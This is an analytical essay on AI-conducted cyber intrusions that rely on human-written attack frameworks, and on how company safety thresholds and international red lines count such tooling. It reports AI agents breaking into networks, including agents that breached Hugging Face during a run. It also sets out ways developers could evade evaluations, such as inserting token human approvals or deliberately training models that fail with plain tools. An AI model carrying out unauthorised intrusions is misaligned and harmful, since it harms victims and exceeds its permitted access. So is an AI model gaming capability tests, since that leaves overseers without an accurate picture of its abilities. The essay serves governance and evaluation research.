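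When a model writes the tooling, how much this reduces human direction depends on what the humans asked for and when the model wrote the code. If the request had specified the five steps, the phases and the rule for moving data, the person would have made those decisions and the model would only have implemented them. The agents at Hugging Face wrote their control program during the intrusion, so they chose its design as part of that run. If they had used a framework that a model wrote a month earlier for another customer, its design would have been settled before the run began, much as if a human had written it.

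Whether an AI system is self-sufficient depends on what counts as part of the system. Without the framework, the planner is equally helpless whether a human or a model wrote it. But if a model wrote the framework and is still available, the planner and that model together have supplied the competence, and they might be able to supply it again for a different network.

Experiments with ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models can build such software, though with uneven results. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had models write complete harnesses, play five games through them and revise all the code twice. Across 27 such sequences, the harnesses scored anywhere from zero to nearly the maximum, and they improved more on those five games than on games held back for testing. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found that developing the harness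 automatically clearly helped on the same benchmark. In one variant, the agent revised its own skills, tools and memory. Failing at a game is much safer than failing at an intrusion, however, and a builder that succeeds once may have been lucky. A claim that the planner and builder are self-sufficient together would need evidence from several networks that neither had seen.

The case is also a problem for anyone who wants to count only human-written tooling as human direction. The victims suffer the same attack whether a person or an AI wrote the code, and an investigator who recovers the code may be unable to tell which did. Classifying by authorship would put the two attacks in different categories even though nothing in either attack shows who wrote the code.

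### An author who never learns of the attack

Suppose a person writes a framework for authorised testing and publishes it. A stranger downloads it and uses it to steal from a bank's customers. The author doesn't know the stranger or the bank, or that the attack happened.

The author's ignorance doesn't change the run in any of the three senses. The author could not have intervened, but neither could an author who read about the attack in the news the next day. The framework rules out the same choices and supplies the same competence whether or not its author learns of the attack, so if built-in decisions reduce discretion at all, they also reduce it when the author is unaware.

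A person can direct an attack without knowing that it is happening. The Morris worm is an example. Morris released it himself, and his rules determined how it entered machines and what it did next, though he could not have known which machines it was entering at any moment. Similarly, someone who writes and launches a program to attack every hospital with a certain security flaw has directed those attacks, even if he never learns which hospitals were hit.

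The difference is in who set the goal. Morris chose the worm's purpose as well as its methods, while the testing framework's developer supplied methods that somebody else put to a new purpose. ARTEX is the closest real case. *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'* (Cox, 2026) reports a statement in which ARTEX's developer denies any association with the attacks and describes them as "entirely counter to my original intent". If that is true, the developer shaped how the attacks proceeded without directing them at anyone.

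This suggests a narrower meaning of "direction" than the one in the revised argument from dependence, where an author directs part of a run if a different choice would have changed it in some way that matters. One might reserve the word for people who also set the goal or the victim, or who could change course during the attack. ARTEX's developer directed part of every ARTEX attack in the broader sense, but none of them in the narrower sense. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) fits the narrower meaning better. It describes agency as the capacity to act "without external direction or control", and says that the direction usually comes from a principal, the person or group on whose behalf the agent acts. A developer who has never heard of an attack is not the agent's principal in it.

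The narrower meaning of "direction" is closer to ordinary speech, and it doesn't imply that the developers of every network scanner direct crimes. But the tooling still reduces the model's discretion, because the model doesn't make the choices that the developer already settled for all attacks. "Shaped by people" would describe such a run more accurately than "directed by people".

### Responsibility for a tool and direction of an attack

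The sense that the developer of an attack framework has a part in what it does may be about responsibility, which doesn't require direction. An owner who leaves a gate open may be responsible if their dog gets out and bites a neighbour, even though they didn't set the dog on anyone. Enea's *The Hugging Face hack* notes that OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, although its staff had not chosen the victim. Conversely, a security tester who attacks the wrong company because a client forged the permission directs the attack but may deserve little of the blame.

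Experiments by Carro and Lagnado show that people readily hold a distant developer responsible. In their basic story, a user tells an AI to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. When the user set only the goal, participants rated the AI as more of a cause than the user, by about 80 to 51. When the user also specified the hacking, they rated the user higher, by 82 to 62. Letting the AI choose the goal as well as the means made no significant difference to its rating. Choosing the means therefore mattered a great deal to these participants, which gives some support to counting decisions about method built into tooling as human direction.

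Another study's scenario also included the company that developed the AI, which had either skipped its security tests or ignored the results. Participants judged the company highly causal in both versions. Its presence lowered their causal ratings of the user but left those of the AI largely unchanged. This is evidence against a simple trade-off between responsibility and the AI's autonomy, in which blaming the developer more would make the AI seem less like the cause. The result is a limited guide to tooling, because the developer in the story released a whole AI system and broke a rule of its own trade, while someone who writes a testing framework may have done neither.

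Carro and Lagnado also split the AI into a language model, which turned the request into steps, and an agentic tool, which carried them out. When the user had set only the goal, participants rated the tool 78 as a cause and the model 69. Applied to Incalmo, that would rank the action layer above the planner. But describing the AI as two parts also lowered the user's rating from about 51 to 25, although the user had done nothing different. Ratings that depend this much on how the system is described can't establish who directed an attack.

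Philosophers have argued over whether an autonomous weapon could cause harm for which no one is responsible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* credits the fullest version of this worry to Robert Sparrow's "Killer Robots" (2007), which argues that if a sophisticated machine causes harm, perhaps neither its programmers, nor the commanders, nor the machine itself would be morally responsible. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, replies that either the machine is a genuine moral agent and bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, or responsibility falls on the people in the causal chain according to what they knew or should have known and whether they could have acted otherwise. On this view, harm that nobody could have foreseen is an accident.

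Robillard also thinks it makes no moral difference whether a set of decision procedures exists as software or as an office full of workers. That seems to favour counting tooling as human direction, since rules that people write would matter as much in code as in an office manual. But an office can have strict rules for some things and leave others to its staff. Calling a language model "autonomous" in the sense of discretion means only that it made choices nobody made for it. That can be true even if the model is not a moral agent, and the operator can be fully responsible for an attack even if the model chose every step.

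By Robillard's standard, whether ARTEX's developer bears any responsibility depends on how foreseeable the misuse was and what the developer could have done about it. The stated intent and the developer's decision to withdraw the public code and end updates are both relevant. None of this affects how many choices the model had in a given attack.

The developer's position would be different if ARTEX had been an online service that ran every attack on the developer's own machines. Even with the same built-in decisions, the developer could have read the objectives as they arrived, refused some and stopped others halfway. Letting an attack continue would then have been a decision about that attack, which a developer can't make when users run downloaded copies.

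## How safety thresholds and red lines treat models with tools

A safety threshold is a level of ability at which a company or government commits to act, for example by adding safeguards or by stopping a model's training. A red line is a level that no AI should reach. Several thresholds and red lines refer to cyberattacks that an AI could carry out by itself. Few specify whether an attack still counts if the AI needed software that people wrote for it, so the answer depends on the wording and on how companies test their models.

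### What the current texts count

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most explicit. It has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A "tool-augmented model" reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems "without human intervention". A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against such targets "given only a high level desired goal".

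The condition about unknown flaws covers models equipped with tools, so a model that needs an elaborate attack framework can still meet it, as long as nobody intervenes during the run. The condition about strategies refers only to a "model" and requires the model to devise the strategy. A strict reader could conclude that an attack following a human-written playbook fails this condition, because the strategy is neither new nor the model's own.

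OpenAI doesn't define "human intervention" and has since paraphrased it loosely. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had judged Critical for cybersecurity. It explained that "with the right tools and access" Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step". This condition is weaker than the original. The operators of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign guided some steps but not all of them, so their campaign would meet only the weaker condition.

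The evidence in the announcement mostly concerns single machines. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI describes no intrusion across a network and doesn't list the tools Astra used. The designation is therefore based on Astra's ability to find and exploit flaws. The best evidence about its multi-host intrusions is AISI's later test on Zero Energy.

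The *Preparedness Framework* also describes "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". OpenAI treats this ability as a subject for research and doesn't require a halt if a model has it. People dispute whether someone who wrote a playbook months earlier has "directed" the attack, and OpenAI doesn't address the question.

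The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, repeats the Critical wording almost exactly as its Tier 3. Its examples of Tier 3 abilities include "self-directed campaign orchestration". That example is narrower than the definition, because attack tooling whose code moves an attack from one phase to the next would do much of the orchestration.

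Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the cyber threshold if it gives attackers enough "uplift", or extra help, with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google measures this against a world without generative AI. A model could cross the threshold without autonomy, by advising a human hacker who types every command, and autonomy alone isn't enough to cross it. The definition doesn't mention tooling, although Google's testing method does.

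The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also defines the danger by its effects. It covers the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks by making them easier for beginners or automating parts of them. The code requires testing with state-of-the-art methods of drawing out a model's abilities, including suitable software and tools around the model.

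Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. None of these mentions cyberattacks. The threshold for misaligned AI comes closest, since it concerns systems with "extensive access to sensitive assets" and some ability to pursue goals autonomously and stealthily. Whether a system meets it depends partly on what access people have given it, so the same model could meet the threshold at one company but not at another.

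The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement in Beijing in March 2024 with several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. In ordinary usage, an "AI system" includes the software around the model, so tooling probably counts. But the statement leaves open who would have crossed the line if one company trained the model, someone else published the framework, and a criminal connected the two.

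| Text | What it asks about | Human-built tooling |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical level | Exploiting unknown flaws without human intervention, or devising new attacks from a goal | Counted in for flaws, unclear for strategies |
| Google, cyber threshold | Extra harm that the model's help makes possible | Ignored in the definition, counted in during tests |
| EU code of practice | Enabling large-scale attacks | Ignored in the definition, counted in during tests |
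| Anthropic, misaligned AI | Systems with sensitive access and some autonomy | Counted in so far as it gives access |
| Beijing statement | Systems able to carry out harmful attacks autonomously | Probably counted in |

None of these thresholds and red lines explicitly excludes tooling. They give a company little basis for dismissing a result because the model used an attack framework, except perhaps in OpenAI's condition about strategies.

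### What happens after a finding

The most drastic consequence in OpenAI's framework applies at the Critical level, where the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it has considerable influence over how long the halt lasts.

The requirement became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. By then OpenAI was already dealing with its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. The company also held back its largest planned training run while smaller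 ones continued. A large run restarted on 28 August, and four days later the company declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The break-in and the concern about Astra together delayed some training by weeks but did not stop development altogether.

Some of OpenAI's new precautions depend on whether a model has tools. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra with tools, and for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol it monitors any reinforcement learning or evaluation that involves tools. It estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

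Google's framework has no comparable halt. If a model reaches the cyber threshold, Google has to judge its safeguards against misuse adequate before releasing the model, but it can continue development without that judgment if it considers the model's weights secure enough against theft.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The February 2026 version replaced this approach with plans for the company and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

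In November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports a delay of six weeks or more. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company wanted stronger safeguards against unauthorised hacking and urged the federal government to adopt pauses in training. A company can delay its own model on a general judgement that it isn't ready, but a government that ordered a pause because of a finding about autonomous cyberattack would have to define that finding, including what software the model may have during the test.

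OpenAI's definition may change too. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

### Why evaluators test with strong tooling

A threshold is meant to give warning before anyone gets hurt, so it should reflect what a model can do with the tools an attacker could assemble. Attackers choose their own software and have no reason to limit a model to a command line if better tools are available.

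OpenAI tests models with "the best presently-available scaffolds" (the software around a model), using the highest settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Google tries to add the software and computing power needed to show the abilities of systems that people are likely to build with the model.

An evaluator who tested Claude Sonnet 4 with only a shell would have reported that the model could seldom break into a network. Testing it with Incalmo would have shown that the report was wrong.

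Tooling also improves after a company tests and releases a model. Attackers connected ARTEX, for example, to existing models. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them when a better framework comes out. OpenAI therefore treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and says it will reassess its tests as techniques change.

The best tooling is hard to choose because it varies with the model. In the Incalmo experiments, a model did worse with some human-written tooling, a set of 19 low-level actions, than with an ordinary shell. A strong model might do best with only a command line. An evaluator who wants an upper estimate should try several kinds of tooling, including almost none, and report the best result.

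### What a result with expert software leaves out

The opposing argument is that a model's success with expert software may be weak evidence of the model's own ability. Perry's depth-first script used no language model and did very well with the same five high-level actions as Incalmo. If a model passes a test that a short script would also pass, the result is a reason for concern about the software.

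The Incalmo experiments offer three possible measures of how dangerous Sonnet 4 is: the 3 networks out of 40 it succeeded on with a shell, the 37 it succeeded on with Incalmo, and the number of extra networks it adds for an attacker who already has Incalmo. If a simple planner would succeed on *x* networks with the same tooling, the third measure is 37 − *x*.

OpenAI's phrase "tool-augmented model" implies counting all 37 successes. Google's comparison with a world without generative AI implies counting only 37 − *x*, assuming attackers in that world would have had the same conventional software. If *x* were 5, the model would add 32 successes, and restricting access to it would protect many victims. If *x* were 35, the model would add only 2, and halting its training would barely reduce this particular danger because attackers who lost access to the model could switch to the script.

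OpenAI makes this kind of comparison when choosing which dangers to track. A danger qualifies only if nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, and no advanced AI. But OpenAI applies this criterion to cyberattacks as a category, not to each test. An evaluator could apply it to a test by running the same tooling with a simple script in place of the model.

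The distinction also affects which precautions make sense. In its section on automated AI research, Google's framework gives a reason against the most expensive protections for model weights: progress will probably come from models built into larger systems rather than from a model alone. Similar reasoning applies to intrusions. Someone who stole the weights of a small model that can attack only through Incalmo would gain little without the action layer, so the layer's exploits would be worth guarding too. If a model needs only a command line, its weights give a thief most of what an attack requires.

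Tooling tailored to the test networks, such as Incalmo's exploit library, can also exaggerate the danger. OpenAI's definition of the Critical level partly prevents this mistake because it requires success against well-defended real systems. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, can steal all the data from a test network with Incalmo and still be far below that level. A threshold that counts tooling can still be hard to cross if the targets are hard enough.

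### Four ways to count

An agreement that referred to autonomous intrusions could count them in at least four ways.

- **Run-time rule:** a run is autonomous if nobody intervened between launch and the end, whatever software it used.
- **Public-tooling rule:** a model crosses the line if it can complete an intrusion unattended with the best tooling that anyone can obtain.
- **General-tools rule:** a model crosses the line only if it can do so with a command line and standard security programs.
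- **Graded report:** evaluators give no yes or no, but list the tooling, its built-in decisions, the help people gave and the choices left to the model.

The run-time rule classifies runs, while the public-tooling and general-tools rules classify models. The table compares the three rules on four cases. In the first, Haiku 3.5 uses Incalmo to attack the replica of Colonial Pipeline's network, which it did successfully in all five trials. The second is GTG-1002, the espionage campaign. In the third, the ARTEX case, an operator connects a cheap model, names a victim and leaves, and the attack succeeds. The known attacks may have involved more supervision. The fourth is GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on Zero Energy.

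| Case | Run-time rule | Public-tooling rule | General-tools rule | Graded report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incalmo with Haiku 3.5 | Autonomous | Over the line, since Incalmo's code is public | Under the line, since no small model took anything with a shell | Researchers fixed the five steps and the exploits; the model chose machines and their order |
| GTG-1002 | Not autonomous, since operators approved major steps | Undecided, since the framework was private | Undecided, since nobody ran the model without the framework | People chose victims and approved escalation; Claude chose many of the methods; control of the phases is unclear |
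| ARTEX, unattended | Autonomous | Over the line | Undecided without a separate test | The developer fixed the agents' roles; the operator chose the victim; the model planned the tasks |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | Autonomous | Over the line, since extra tooling is optional | Over the line | AISI set the goal; the model found the route and made its own tools |

The rules differ most clearly on Haiku 3.5. The model ran alone, using an action layer that anyone can download, but it could not have succeeded without that layer. An authority should count the result if it wants to know whether an attacker could use this combination, but not if it wants to know whether the company has trained a capable hacker.

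The run-time rule is least suited to GTG-1002. It classifies a large espionage campaign as harmless because people spent a few minutes approving certain steps. Those approvals matter for deciding who is to blame, but they did little to reduce the danger to the victims.

Investigators can't apply the general-tools rule to either of the real attacks, because it requires a new experiment with the same model. They may not know which model an attacker used, or may be unable to obtain that version. The run-time rule requires complete logs, which investigators seldom have. A threshold for models and a rule for reporting incidents will therefore probably need different tests.

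All the yes-or-no rules give the same result for Astra, so the dispute over tooling now matters much less in practice for the strongest models. It matters more for cheap models that fail with a command line but succeed with a framework. Company thresholds may miss these models because companies focus their testing on their most advanced ones.

### How a party could exploit each rule

If two rival states or competing companies agreed to stop training any model that crosses a red line, each would have a reason to keep its own models on the permitted side.

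The easiest way to evade the run-time rule is to add a person. If an operator clicks "yes" once an hour, the run no longer counts as autonomous, even though it does exactly the same things. A developer could also divide an intrusion into short runs and have someone start each one, since launching a run doesn't count as intervening in it. Inspectors could respond by repeating the intrusion with software that approves every request and starts each run when the last one ends. If the attack still succeeds, the person wasn't necessary. This check is similar to Feng and colleagues' test of the least help an agent needs.

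The public-tooling rule encourages secrecy. A state that kept its best framework private, as GTG-1002 did, could test its model with weaker public software and report that the model failed. The rule could also be used against a rival, since publishing a powerful framework might suddenly put the rival's models over the line. People may also disagree about whether a framework is still public when its developer has withdrawn it but copies still circulate, as with ARTEX. OpenAI's phrase "best presently-available" is better in this respect because it can also cover a company's private tooling.

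The general-tools rule gives developers a reason to build attack skill into software instead of the model. A company could train a model that fails to carry out attacks with a command line, and supply an action layer alongside it. The combination would be as dangerous as a stronger model, but the model would pass the safety test. The company could also stretch the definition of a standard security program or set a token budget too small for the model to succeed.

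A graded report is harder to cheat with a single trick, but a party could write it vaguely. For example, "The model has five high-level functions" is true of Incalmo but leaves out the exploit library. A party could also report everything honestly and carry on training, because a list of built-in decisions doesn't require anyone to act. Inspectors would need to read the code and repeat some runs with parts of it removed. They would also have to keep the full list confidential, since attackers could use a precise account of which tooling makes a model dangerous. Companies could put a public summary in the safety reports they already publish. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for instance, includes a separate section on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities, in its cybersecurity assessment.

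A rule that triggers a halt seems safest if it is based on tests of the model with the best available tooling, because a missed danger could harm people who never agreed to the risk. The graded report should accompany that result and also show how the model performs with general-purpose tools and how the tooling performs with a simple script, so that the parties could tell whether to restrict the model, the software or both.

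They would also have to agree on how long a result remains valid. A model that passed in June 2026 might have failed in August with the same weights, once ARTEX was available. A halt in training would come too late for a model already released, so the agreement would need a separate rule for models in use.
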